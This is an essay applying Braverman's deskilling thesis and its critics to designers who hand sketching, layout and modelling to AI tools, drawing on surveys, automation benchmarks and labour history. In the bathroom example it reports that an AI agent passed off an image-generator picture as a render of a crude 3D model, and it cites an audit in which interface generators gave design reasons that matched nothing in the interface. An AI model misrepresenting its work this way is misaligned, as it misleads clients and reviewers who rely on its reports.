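# Braverman's deskilling thesis and designers who delegate craft work to AI

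## What deskilling means and what designers hand over to AI

Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires or that a worker has. The term belongs to a long argument about the labour process, meaning the way employers organise, divide, equip and control the work of production. Harry Braverman started that argument in 1974, when he claimed that employers use the division of labour and machinery to take skill out of work, so that a few people plan and the rest carry out the plans. A similar question now arises for designers of interfaces, products, graphics and buildings. Their job has always included craft work, which is the hands-on work of sketching, drawing, layout, modelling, prototyping and refining, and AI systems can do a growing share of it from a written request.

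### One designer, three kinds of skill

Suppose an interface designer at a pharmacy chain has to make the screen where patients reorder their medicines. A few years ago she would have filled a page with small pen sketches, picked two, laid them out in a drawing program, and spent a day or two on spacing, lettering and awkward cases such as an expired prescription. Now she types a paragraph describing the screen and gets a finished-looking mock-up. She reads it, asks for changes and fixes a few things by hand. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, describe this as the recurring pattern in tools that generate interfaces, such as Uizard, Visily, Figma Make and Google's Stitch. The user writes a free-form prompt, the tool produces one complete and polished design, and the user then refines it.

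If skill means what a designer can do, she loses none on the first day she delegates her drawing to an AI tool, since she still draws as well as she did the week before. After three years of prompting, she may draw worse. Measuring her unaided performance, meaning how well she draws without the tool, would show whether she has lost skill.

The skill her job demands is a separate matter, and it changed as soon as her employer changed the routine. She no longer needs to lay out a screen by hand, but she may need other skills. *Craft* (2026), a survey report from the investment firms Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, found that 50% of responding designers had released AI-generated code in a live product, although only 20% called themselves design engineers. The share was 68% at early-stage companies and 33% at publicly traded ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on who answered. If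 the pharmacy designer now answers for working software as well as its appearance, her job demands more than it used to, even as her drawing skills decline.

Skill is also what employers and society recognise and pay for. An employer who hires a designer buys her labour power, or capacity to work, by the hour, without knowing how much work it will yield. Employers cannot see her skill directly, so they judge it by a portfolio, a job title, a degree, or a general belief about how hard the work is. Her manager might conclude that anyone can write a prompt and offer her successor less, even though she is as able as ever and the job is harder. Her pay may also rise because firms are competing for people who know the new tools, even while she slowly forgets how to draw. The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn separated skill in much the same three ways in *Brothers* (1983), her study of the men who set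 type for newspapers.

AI can reduce a designer's own skill without reducing the skill her job requires, or the reverse, and her pay can change independently of both. A drawing test without the tool would measure the first, an analysis of job advertisements the second, and a wage survey the third. Pay is only part of a designer's professional worth, which also includes the standing and self-respect that her skill gives her. She could keep her salary while losing much of both.

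### Why it might matter who does the drawing

One reply is that designers need not regret giving up drawing, because their real contribution is deciding what the screen should be, and drawing was only a slow way to record that decision. Writers on work call deciding what to make and how *conception*, and carrying it out *execution*. If the two can be cleanly separated, a designer can give execution to a machine and keep everything that matters.

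Two older ideas make the clean separation doubtful. One is tacit skill, which people learn mostly by practice and use reliably but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which anyone can pick out of a crowd without being able to explain how. The pharmacy designer uses this kind of skill when she sees that a screen is too crowded before she can name what is crowding it. She cannot type such knowledge into a prompt in advance. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on a related difficulty, which is that people who generate interfaces struggle to say what they want and then to trace how their words shaped the result.

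The other idea comes from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he followed an architecture student, Petra, whose school building would not fit its sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, laid tracing paper over her sketches and drew the classrooms stepping down the hill. He then noticed that the drops in level would make nooks of about a child's height, which he had not planned. He judged the result and drew again with a changed idea of the building. Schön called this loop of drawing, seeing and revising a conversation with the situation. If he was right, making is part of deciding, and a designer who stops making gives up some chances to change her mind.

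A designer working on a pharmacy screen might draw a list of eight medicines, notice that they run out on different days, and realise that arranging the screen by date would serve patients better. If she prompts an AI for a list instead, she gets a good-looking list but may not realise that another arrangement would be better.

Still, a designer can go through Schön's loop without drawing by hand, because a generated mock-up is also something to look at and react to. A designer who makes ten mock-ups in an hour may see more than one who draws two. What she sees seems to depend partly on how the tool works. Chen and colleagues had 24 professionals from one software company, a mix of designers and product managers, use both Stitch and a prototype called MindSpan. MindSpan first asked for the user, the goal and the tasks, then set out a range of alternatives before drawing rough mock-ups. The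 participants found that starting from many alternatives challenged their assumptions more and led them to possibilities they would have overlooked. Yet they rated Stitch's polished output as the better match for their stage of work and for communicating ideas. The workshops lasted an hour, and the researchers collected opinions rather than measuring skill, so the study cannot show how years of using either method would affect designers. It does suggest that designers can keep some of what Schön described when they move to prompting, if the tool supports it and they choose to use it that way.

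The two ideas also explain why newcomers need a separate term, never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because a machine now does the work through which people learned it. A junior who joins the pharmacy's team next year may never draw the fifty dull screens from which the older designer learned what crowding looks like. He has lost no skill, so comparing his abilities before and after he started using the tool would show no damage. To find the damage, researchers would have to compare him with juniors who learned by drawing.

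Both the junior and the older designer will be responsible for oversight, meaning that they check the AI's output. This requires the competence to find errors and the authority to correct or reject them. A designer who notices that the reorder button is missing for expired prescriptions but cannot delay the release has the competence without the authority. Reading the tool's explanation of its design is a poor substitute for inspecting the interface. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of five interface generators by Imteyaz and co-workers, which found that more than a quarter of the design reasons given to users matched nothing in the interface.

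### How much designers have handed over

The best recent count by role comes from Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026), in *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*. They surveyed designers online between August 2025 and February 2026 and compared 337 of them in three roles. UX/UI designers work on user experience and user interfaces, while "product designer" is a looser title covering both physical goods and apps. Each person answered questions about their most recent project for each phase of the Double Diamond, a standard map of design work. Designers research the problem in the Discover phase, settle what the problem is in Define, create and try out solutions in Develop, and finish and release one in Deliver.

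| | Product | Industrial | UX/UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers surveyed | 119 | 119 | 99 |
| Used AI in at least one phase | 88.2% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Daily users, among those who used AI | 54.3% | 28.4% | 60.9% |
| Estimated use in Define | 85.5% | 58.7% | 87.2% |
| Estimated use in Develop | 72.7% | 45.4% | 43.9% |

The last two rows are the model's estimates for a typical designer in each role. Industrial designers use AI less, seemingly mostly because they make physical things. When Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami held project type and country constant, the difference between roles was no longer statistically significant, but the odds of using AI on a physical project were about a quarter of those on a digital one.

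AI use fell across the design phases. In the whole sample, 248 designers (74%) used AI in Discover, 229 in Define, 179 in Develop and 146 (43%) in Deliver. They used it most while working out what to make and least while finishing it, which would surprise anyone who thinks of AI as a tool for execution. Among UX/UI designers, whose products are usually entirely digital, estimated use halved between Define and Develop.

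Some of that fall may come from the questionnaire. It offered ChatGPT as a tick box in every phase except Develop, which must have lowered the count of tools there. The omission should not have affected the figures above, because respondents answered a yes-or-no question about AI use before they saw the list of tools. Fatigue is harder to rule out. The phases always came in the same order, and each "yes" led to more questions, so a tired respondent had a reason to answer "no" in later phases.

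The sample is a bigger worry because the respondents may not resemble designers in general. The researchers recruited through professional networks and online groups and let the survey spread from person to person (snowball sampling). Of the 337 respondents, 145 (43%) were in Iran, and they had less than half the odds of using AI that designers elsewhere had. Adoption in other countries may therefore have been higher than the table suggests. The comparison left out graphic designers, of whom only 40 replied, and had no separate group for architects.

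Use is also a weak measure of delegation. A designer who asked for one mood image and one who generated every screen would both have answered "yes" for Develop. The survey shows that most of these designers had AI somewhere in their work by the winter of 2025–26, but it did not measure how much drawing they had given up.

### What AI can finish without a designer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much commissioned work can be delegated entirely to an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software. It uses 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had done the work for clients. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide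 whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Design makes up a large part of the collection. Its 23 categories include 3D modelling and computer-aided design, graphic and editorial design, product design, building and landscape architecture, interior design, branding and logos, presentation design, and web and mobile design. One brief is to remodel an engagement ring around a stone of a different cut. Another is to produce a measured floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, using a scanned plan and site photographs.

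In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Agents delivered floor plans that did not match the client's sketch, and houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. The few successes included advertisements and logos. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain presumably came from better working conditions, since the testers now gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Still, the best rate had risen about sixfold in less than a year, so many of the survey answers from the previous autumn and winter describe designers who had weaker tools. The July figure is probably out of date too, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and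 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announces a successor to Fable 5 with better coding, reasoning and vision.

The 15.8% figure pools design with audio, data analysis and other work, so it is not the share of design work that AI could do in July. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and made sure every brief contained all the information needed. Somebody had therefore already done much of the conception. The pharmacy designer's agent, for example, would start from a brief that already specified sorting the medicines by date.

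Results are worse when the agent has to gather its own context. The research organisation Epoch AI tested leading models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for human work, which leaves someone to work out what is missing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

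The bathroom project shows how hard that can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a 3D model of the room and an attractive picture that supposedly showed it. The 3D model was a crude, untextured shape, and the picture had come from an image generator. To catch this, a reviewer had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. Verification capacity is the ability of a person or organisation to detect a specified kind of error, such as this one, without the usual automated check. The automated checks were unreliable here. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%.

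## Braverman's argument and six predictions for designers

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) tried to explain which workers employers assign to a task and how much they pay them. He argued that employers buy only as much skill as each part of a job needs, and that they keep reorganising the work so that most parts need less. The same question arises when an employer has to pay someone to open the 3D file and discover that the bathroom model is unusable.

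### What Braverman set out to explain

Braverman (1920–1976) served a four-year apprenticeship as a coppersmith in a naval shipyard and spent fourteen years in the metal trades. Copper work was disappearing as new materials came in, so he moved on to pipefitting, sheet metal and structural steel. He later became a publishing executive, designed office routines himself, and twice went through a firm's change to computerised systems. He therefore knew the process he described both as a worker and as a manager.

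Braverman started from two common claims about modern jobs that seemed at odds, though the same writers sometimes made both. One was that jobs demanded ever more education and intelligence, and the other was that they were so finely divided that they bored the people who did them. Braverman thought that production as a whole did draw on more science than before, but that managers and engineers held most of that knowledge while most workers understood less and less of what they were doing. He wanted to know whether skill was spreading evenly or becoming concentrated in a few people, rather than whether its average level was rising.

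John Bellamy Foster, who introduced the 1998 edition, points out that Braverman never used the word "deskilling". Many readers have still reduced his argument to the claim that work becomes more menial, a reading that Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* rejects as too simple. So if a survey found that the average designer knew more than the average designer did ten years ago, Braverman could accept the result and ask how many designers shared in the gain.

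### Why employers want to control the work

Critics have attacked almost every step of Braverman's argument. It begins with what an employer gets for a wage. A factory owner who buys a ton of steel knows what will arrive, but if he buys a week of a designer's labour power, how much design he gets depends on her skill, tools and mood, and on how closely he supervises her.

Early manufacturers tried to avoid this uncertainty by handing out cloth or metal to people who worked at home and paying them by the piece for finished work. Braverman argued that this system could not develop further because the manufacturer could fix the price but could not change how people did the work. A company that buys a logo from a freelancer for a fixed fee is in much the same position today. His argument therefore applies most directly to employed designers, and applies to freelancers only where the client can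 dictate the method or easily find someone cheaper.

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, was a young foreman at the Midvale Steel Works when, by his account, he found that the machinists had agreed to produce about a third of what they could. He admitted that this was sensible, because the company paid by the piece and would cut the rate once output rose, so they would have worked harder for the same money. He fined them, halved the rates of some and trained labourers to take over their lathes, but it still took him about three years to overcome their resistance. He decided that the underlying trouble was that his men together knew perhaps ten times as much about the work as he did, so he could not tell how long a job should take.

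Braverman found three principles in Taylor's solution. The first is that managers gather what workers know. Taylor spent 26 years studying how to cut metal. He identified twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, and ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. He then reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job, so a machinist no longer had to rely on his own judgement.

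Next, managers take over the planning. Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he contrasted his system with older management, which left each workman to solve the problems of his trade. He thought workmen were intelligent enough to develop a science of their own work, but he told a congressional committee that they had neither the time nor the money, so management should pay for the research. Braverman observed that management would then also own the results.

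Finally, managers use this knowledge to specify each task in advance, telling the worker what to do, how to do it and how long it should take.

A pharmacy chain could apply all three principles without AI. It could study how its best designers lay out screens and have a central team turn their habits into a design system, which is a set of rules and ready-made components. It could then give its other designers tickets that list which components to assemble and by when.

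Machinery lets an employer build the instructions into the equipment. Braverman's main example was numerical control, in which a coded tape guides a machine tool. A machinist could have prepared the tape, since he knew how to cut metal, but employers usually preferred to divide his job among a programmer who planned the cuts, an operator who punched the tape and another who minded the machine. Braverman quoted one response to a survey of companies. It put the cost of training a conventional machinist at about twelve times that of training an operator for the new system. From this he inferred that four months of training could replace four years. That is a lot to infer from one cost estimate, although he added that experience confirmed it.

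Braverman blamed employers' choices for this, not the machine. He noted elsewhere that a modern pin-making machine had recombined all the steps that separate workers used to perform. A small team could in principle understand, run and improve the whole process. An AI tool might do the same for a designer who can now take a screen from first idea to working code. Braverman's argument implies that employers will seldom use the tool that way if dividing the work costs less.

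This also happened in offices. As planning left the workshop, firms hired large staffs to draw, schedule and keep records, and those staffs grew big enough to divide too. Taylor had already warned that "brain workers" must have enough work to keep them busy all day. Braverman called Taylor's second principle the separation of conception from execution, rather than of "mental and manual labour", because an employer can also split mental work, leaving one person to decide and another to carry out the decision at a desk.

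### Draughtsmen, engineers and early computer-aided design

Braverman wrote directly about people who design things for a living. He estimated that in 1970 about 3% of American workers held the technical knowledge needed to run the country's industries. This group included architects, designers, draughtsmen, engineers and scientists, but he doubted that all of them used much of that knowledge. He thought many draughtsmen only repeated simple tasks they had learned quickly. In early 1971 draughtsmen earned an average of $170 a week, hardly more than the $167 craftsmen and foremen earned.

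Engineers had become numerous enough for employers to divide their work as well. Braverman's example was the team that designed a new car-frame plant for the A. O. Smith Company in the 1950s. Managers rated every engineer with labels such as "capable designers" and "medium designers", and broke the design into segments. They asked group leaders to "put on blinders" and ignore the other segments, because fitting the segments together was engineering management's job. Braverman conceded that the company was short of time, but said that many large projects worked in a similar way.

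Simple computer-aided design already existed. To design a small electric motor, an engineer filled in a form stating the required performance. The computer chose standard parts, calculated the windings and printed a list of what to build. Braverman said that such programs replaced engineers and draughtsmen with data-entry clerks and machine operators, and concentrated design knowledge among fewer people.

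The motor form resembles a prompt because the user describes a result and the machine produces the design. But an engineer can list a motor's requirements in a table of figures, while the pharmacy designer cannot specify her whole screen in advance.

Braverman's evidence for this part of the argument is thin. His sources on computer-aided design describe the technology, and he gave no figures on what happened to jobs at firms that adopted it. Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist, later examined design offices more closely.

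The pay figures are better evidence, but they may have another explanation. Between 1929 and 1954, engineers' median salaries fell by a third relative to the wages of full-time manufacturing workers. Braverman took this from the economists David Blank and George Stigler, who attributed the long relative decline to the supply of engineers growing faster than demand. A glut of graduates can lower a profession's pay even if nobody has simplified its work, and that could happen to designers too.

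### The Babbage principle in a design studio

In 1776, Adam Smith gave three reasons for an employer to divide a job that one good worker can do alone: people get faster with practice, they waste no time switching tasks, and they think of machines to help them. The English mathematician Charles Babbage added a fourth, known as the Babbage principle, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), and Braverman considered it the most important of the four. If one person does the whole job, the employer must hire someone who can do its hardest part and pay that person the same rate for the easy parts. If the employer divides the job, he can buy exactly as much skill as each part requires.

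Babbage calculated the saving for pin-making. A boy who helped to make the heads earned fourpence-halfpenny a day, while the man who coated the pins with tin earned six shillings, sixteen times as much. Paying the tinner to do every step would have made the labour nearly four times as expensive, even if he did each step as fast as its specialist. Babbage held that the principle also applied to mental work.

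The same calculation can be done for a design studio, using invented figures. A client wants a set of screens that takes 40 hours to design. Deciding how the service should work takes 8 of those hours and requires a senior designer, who costs $60 an hour. The other 32 hours go on layout, variations and finishing, which a junior can do for $20 an hour. An AI tool can produce the junior's share for $40, but the senior designer then has to check it.

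| Who does the work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senior designer alone | 40 × $60 | $2,400 |
| Senior designer and junior | 8 × $60 + 32 × $20 | $1,120 |
| Senior designer and AI, no checking | 8 × $60 + $40 | $520 |
| Senior designer and AI, 5 hours of checking | $520 + 5 × $60 | $820 |
| Senior designer and AI, 10 hours of checking | $520 + 10 × $60 | $1,120 |

Dividing the job cuts its cost by more than half before any AI is involved. Using AI instead of the junior then saves the studio money only if the senior designer spends less than 10 hours finding and fixing mistakes. The tool's price hardly matters, because it is less than the cost of one hour of the senior designer's time. If the tool were free, the limit would rise by only 40 minutes.

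For a designer who works alone, the work costs $2,400 without AI, so AI saves her money as long as checking takes less than 31 hours and 20 minutes. On these figures, people who never divided their work have more reason to use AI than a studio that already employs low-paid juniors.

The studio could also apply Babbage's principle to the checking. If it pays a $20-an-hour worker to check, the limit rises from 10 hours to 30. But that worker might pass a screen that hides the reorder button, because finding that error may take the same skill as designing the screen properly. The table leaves out the cost of missing such an error.

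The table also omits what the junior learned during those 32 hours. Once the studio stops hiring juniors, it stops training the people who would later do the $60 work. Each studio may hope to hire those people from other studios, but this cannot work if every studio stops hiring juniors.

The example also departs from the pattern Braverman described. Taylor wanted cheaper workers to replace expensive ones, but in the studio the AI replaces the cheaper worker and the expensive one stays. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* quotes the economist Paul Sweezy, who wrote the foreword to Braverman's book, as saying that automation always cuts costs by saving labour. The labour it saves first need not be skilled. A studio that dismissed its juniors would raise the average skill of its staff without anyone becoming more skilled.

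### Six predictions

Braverman died decades before AI could generate a screen from a written description, so the predictions below are inferences from his argument. He described a tendency, and Foster defends him by saying that other forces can modify it without removing it. This defence can excuse any awkward case unless we say in advance what evidence would count against each prediction.

1. Employers will split design jobs so that they buy costly skill only where they need it. At the pharmacy chain, one expensive designer would settle how reordering works, and cheaper staff would write prompts and tidy the results. Evidence against this would be firms that give each designer more of the job, from research to working code, and go on doing so as they grow. Size matters because dividing work pays only when there is enough of it to keep each specialist busy. A start-up whose one designer does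 everything is therefore a weak counterexample, and a large company organised that way would be a strong one.

2. A smaller share of people will decide what to make, and a larger share will finish or check it. Researchers would need to measure how designers spend their hours, since someone with the title "product designer" may spend the whole week correcting generated screens. The prediction would be wrong if designers spent as much of their time as before, or more, on defining problems and choosing between alternatives. It would also be wrong if AI finished the work so well that employers needed hardly anyone to finish or check it. Many designers would then have lost their jobs, but the jobs that remained would not have become less skilled.

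3. Training time and entry requirements will fall. The best evidence against this would be that newcomers who use AI still take as long as their predecessors to become good enough to work without supervision. Job advertisements are a weaker test because employers can demand more qualifications simply because they have plenty of applicants. Braverman quoted a government task force which found that office jobs once held by high-school graduates were going to people who had attended college, although the work had become no harder. Advertisements could also ask for more experience on average because the junior posts had vanished, even if no remaining job had changed.

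4. Pay and bargaining power will fall for people who do the execution. If more people can do a task with a tool, an employer can replace anyone who asks for too much, as Taylor did when he taught labourers to run the lathes. The prediction would fail if pay for layout, retouching and model-making kept up with pay for similar work that AI does not affect, even where employers use AI heavily. A fall in pay would not be enough to confirm it, because a recession or a surplus of design graduates could have the same effect. Bargaining power needs its own evidence, such as whether designers can still turn down a low rate or an impossible deadline.

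5. Knowledge of how to design will pass from workers to systems that other people own. A company can record its designers' prompts and corrections, or rent a model that a supplier has trained on other people's finished work. Training on finished work gets round an obstacle that Taylor faced, since a model can pick up patterns that no designer has ever put into words. To test the prediction, researchers could give an expert and a novice the same tool and the same brief. If the expert's results were still much better, a good deal of the knowledge would have stayed with her. It would also count against the prediction if designers could take their prompts, component libraries and customised models to the next employer.

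6. The designers who remain will lose the ability to do the whole job unaided. Braverman claimed that workers in each industry were far less capable of running it than workers had been fifty years earlier. He was comparing generations and did not test anyone's skill. For designers, the prediction covers both experienced people who forget and newcomers who never learn. It would fail if designers who had delegated their drawing for years did as well without the tool as similar designers who had kept drawing, and if juniors trained with AI matched juniors trained without it. Even if the prediction came true, Braverman's explanation could be wrong. A freelancer with no boss may stop drawing just because prompting is quicker. If freelancers like her lost as much skill as employees whose managers had divided up their work, convenience would explain the loss better than control by employers.

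## What the critics of the deskilling thesis argued

Many of Braverman's critics were Marxists or close to Marxism, and agreed with him that employers need to control work. But they doubted that deskilling was the only way to do so, or even the usual way.

### Control without deskilling

In 1977 the economist Andrew Friedman distinguished two management strategies. Under *direct control*, managers supervise workers closely, threaten them and leave them little to decide. Under *responsible autonomy*, managers give workers leeway and try to win their loyalty, so that they use their initiative on the firm's behalf. Qin and Cheon (2026), who trace this debate for researchers in human–computer interaction in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, report that in Friedman's view Braverman had analysed direct control, whereas workers' resistance and the limits of coercion had led managers to rely increasingly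 on responsible autonomy.

Responsible autonomy is useful to employers when managers cannot foresee everything. If the pharmacy chain's designer gets a ticket listing the components to assemble, she has little reason to point out that nobody has thought of expired prescriptions. She probably will point it out if she is responsible for whether patients manage to reorder. Friedman expected firms to extend this trust to workers who were hard to replace and to keep the others under direct control. His argument therefore weakens the prediction that employers will split design jobs, but only while designers are hard to replace. Once AI makes it easy to find someone who can produce a decent layout, the chain has less reason to trust the people who do layouts.

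Richard Edwards, another economist, described three forms of control in *Contested Terrain* (1979). In *simple control*, typical of small firms, an owner or foreman gives orders in person and backs them with favours and threats. In *technical control*, managers build the pace and order of the work into the machinery, as on an assembly line. In *bureaucratic control*, which he thought had become dominant in large firms, managers rely on written rules, job grades and career ladders.

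Designers can face all three kinds of control. The founder of a studio may review every screen herself, while a larger firm may use a software queue that assigns each component and times the work. A very large firm may promote designers according to a written list of the skills expected at each grade. Such a list need not make anyone's job simpler. A designer can do skilled work and still do it the company's way because her promotion depends on doing so.

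Braverman answered talk of autonomy by dismissing schemes for worker participation, which he said let people choose among a few options that managers had designed. A designer who picks one of four generated screens has roughly that sort of freedom. Employers also give professionals less autonomy than Friedman's argument might suggest. Thompson (2010), in *The Capitalist Labour Process*, cites the 2001 UK Skills Survey, in which workers' autonomy over their tasks had fallen most sharply among technical and professional employees.

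People can lose discretion without losing skill, so the survey supports Braverman on control but does not settle whether workers lost skill. If employers can control designers through targets and promotions, the prediction that they will split design jobs has to depend on the wages they would save under the Babbage principle.

### Why workers go along with it

Braverman deliberately left workers' feelings about their jobs out of his book. The sociologist Michael Burawoy thought this made it impossible to explain why people work as hard as they do. In the mid-1970s he took a job as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago, which he described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Operators earned a bonus for producing more than a set quota. They called this "making out" and turned it into a game. They competed with one another, worked out which jobs had easy quotas, and took satisfaction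 in a good day, so managers seldom had to push them to work.

Burawoy argued that anyone who plays a game accepts its rules. An operator wondering whether he can beat today's quota does not ask who set it or who keeps the profit on what he makes. Burawoy called this *consent*, and used it to explain how workers could take part in their own exploitation while feeling they were acting freely.

Burawoy's talk *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory* identifies three assumptions in Braverman's account: that employers believe separating conception from execution serves them, that they have the power to impose it, and that it does serve them. Burawoy doubted all three and said taking skill from workers had at times "created more trouble than it was worth". He also thought Braverman had mistaken American conditions for capitalism in general. American firms mechanised before most of their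 workers had unions, whereas British firms faced an organised workforce when they mechanised, and those workers kept more control of the shop floor.

Even American craftsmen could resist for a long time. Carbonell, in *Harry Braverman et les transformations du travail*, cites the historian David Montgomery's work on early twentieth-century machinists, who long controlled their hours, pace and the price of their work, and kept less skilled workers out.

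Braverman described workers' hostility as a "subterranean stream" that surfaces when jobs are plentiful or employers push too hard. Woodcock, Briley and colleagues (2026), who quote this in *Braverman and Class Composition*, concede that he never developed the idea. In *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, Cohen criticised Braverman's critics for treating control, rather than exploitation, as the central issue. As Woodcock and colleagues summarise her case, workers often care more about their pay and how hard they have to work than about control. The pharmacy designer might not mind losing the drawing work, but she might strongly object if her manager now expected ten screens in the time she used to spend on one.

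Where designers are scarce or organised, resistance makes the predicted split jobs and falling pay less likely. Consent may explain how designers could lose the ability to work unaided even if nobody orders them to stop drawing. Getting a good screen in three prompts can be a game too. If her team admires speed, a designer may willingly give up drawing and feel she is getting better at her job. This explanation falls between control and convenience because her employer rewards the habit without demanding it. Researchers could test it by comparing designers whose employers score their output with designers who use the same tools but are not scored.

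### Who counts as skilled

Braverman judged modern work against that of the craftsman, who both planned and carried out a job. Burawoy called this a "lost paradise" and thought it a poor picture of work before the large corporation. Figures that the management scholar Paul Adler uses for another purpose support Burawoy. In *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (2004), Adler reports that craftsmen and foremen together made up 11% of the American workforce in 1900, labourers outside farms and mines 13%, and people who worked on farms 38%.

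Braverman denied that he wanted to go back, and wrote of his "nostalgia for an age not yet come into being". But the objection still matters for testing his claims about designers. The pharmacy designer resembled a craftsman because she used to take a screen from first sketch to finished layout, while a designer who spent ten years resizing banners to somebody else's template did not. Comparing today's AI users only with designers like her would exaggerate the loss.

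Phillips and Taylor (1980), in *Sex and skill*, questioned the idea of skill itself, arguing that people often call work skilled because of who does it. In British packaging, for example, employers treated women who made paper boxes on hand-fed machines as unskilled. Women who made cartons ranked as semi-skilled because men did that work too, even though the process was more automated and took less concentration. They wrote the paper for a 1979 conference on deskilling and offered it as a set of questions rather than a finished position.

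Cockburn's study of newspaper compositors shows how men could defend the label "skilled". Their union had kept women out of the trade for generations, and a long apprenticeship limited the number of newcomers. When computerised typesetting introduced a keyboard like a typist's, many of the men saw using it as women's work. More recently, Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026), in their *Introduction* to an anniversary issue on Braverman's book, describe a commentary by Renyi Hong on the shortcomings of a view of craft as "skilled, white, and male".

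An employer who renames AI-assisted layout "production" might hire juniors to do it and pay them less, even though the work still takes as good an eye as before. The predictions about training and pay could therefore come true without any loss of skill. They may also come true sooner in some professions than in others. In many countries, only registered architects may call themselves architects, while anyone can use the title of interface designer.

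Skill is still more than a label. Adler argues that the label sits on top of two real things, the complexity of a person's tasks and the work of coordinating with other people, and notes that researchers can in principle measure complexity by the training it takes. Braverman also distrusted labels. He complained that official statistics rated factory operatives as semi-skilled just because they worked with machines, though he was less suspicious of the word "craftsman".

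### Which way skill has gone

Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised the thesis on theory, evidence and method, using the computerisation of clerical work to illustrate the weaknesses of method. A case study of one office can show that a machine made a job simpler, but not that jobs in general are getting simpler, especially if researchers pick offices where a new machine has just arrived. The result also depends on how much skill the job required beforehand, since a clerk who copied figures by hand all day had little skill for a computer to remove. The same caution applies to any study of a single design team that has just bought an AI tool.

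Adler used national figures, which avoid the problem of hand-picked cases, to argue that skill had risen. He estimated the figures for 2000 because the census had merged some of its categories.

| Share of the US workforce | 1900 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers and farm labourers | 38% | 3% | 4% |
| Operatives and other labourers | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Craftsmen and foremen | 11% | 14% | 12% |
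| Clerical workers | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Professional and technical workers | 4% | 14% | 16% |

Much of the change came from people leaving farms, and Braverman objected that such tables don't account for how much a farmer has to know. But the figures still count against his thesis when farm work is left out. Among other workers, the share of operatives and labourers fell from about 40% to 13% over the century, and the share of professional and technical workers rose from about 6% to 17%. The share of craftsmen and foremen did fall, from about 17% to 13%.

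Braverman also argued that jobs labelled "craftsman" had come to require less skill over time. Adler saw some truth in this but thought it took "a huge effort of imagination" to find overall deskilling in the figures. He cited a 1988 review by Kenneth Spenner, in which almost every American study with an independent measure of skill pointed to a modest rise.

The share of American 17-year-olds who had finished high school also rose, from 6% in 1900 to more than 80% by the end of the century. Braverman had already argued that school keeps unemployed young people off the streets and that many jobs make little use of what it teaches. Adler answered with research by the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz showing that high school and college continued to raise people's pay even as graduates became far more common. This is hard to explain unless employers needed at least some of what graduates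 knew.

This is strong evidence against a general law of deskilling, but we can infer much less from it about designers. A table of occupations shows a gain in skill when a labourer's daughter becomes a designer, and it would show the same gain even if every design job had become simpler in the meantime. Of the six predictions, the one about shorter training and lower entry requirements fares worst, because for a century the trend was toward more schooling.

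### Adler's case for shared methods

Adler, also a Marxist, explained the rise using Marx's idea that capitalism *socialises* production, meaning that work comes to depend more on knowledge from the wider society and less on what one person or workshop has learned alone. On this view, autonomy is the wrong thing to measure, because a worker who loses it comes to depend more on other people, which may mean taking their orders or working with them.

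Adler's best example is NUMMI, a unionised car plant in California that General Motors and Toyota owned jointly and Toyota ran. It opened with almost the whole workforce of an old General Motors factory. Every task had a standard method, as Taylor advocated, but the workers timed the tasks and compared methods themselves. New recruits had more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, compared with 42 at a typical big American carmaker. One worker told Adler that because everyone did a job the same way, they could trace a fault to its source and fix it.

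Adler found something similar in software. He interviewed developers and managers in four units of a large consulting firm that had adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how systematically an organisation develops software. Many welcomed the written procedures because they now understood what their colleagues were doing and why. Others worried that a process less dependent on particular people would make their jobs less secure. Adler also reported that managers at NUMMI sometimes sacrificed safety for profit, and he called his chapter's argument "assertion rather than demonstration".

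Braverman would see the pharmacy chain's design system as management collecting what designers know. Adler could answer that each designer now benefits from what her colleagues have learned about, say, error messages. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether she can change the system's rules. The workers at NUMMI could revise a bad method, but a designer who rents an AI model has no such say in how the supplier trains it. Adler's argument therefore weakens the prediction that knowledge will pass to systems other people own if designers write and revise the system themselves. It weakens the prediction much less if they rent a model.

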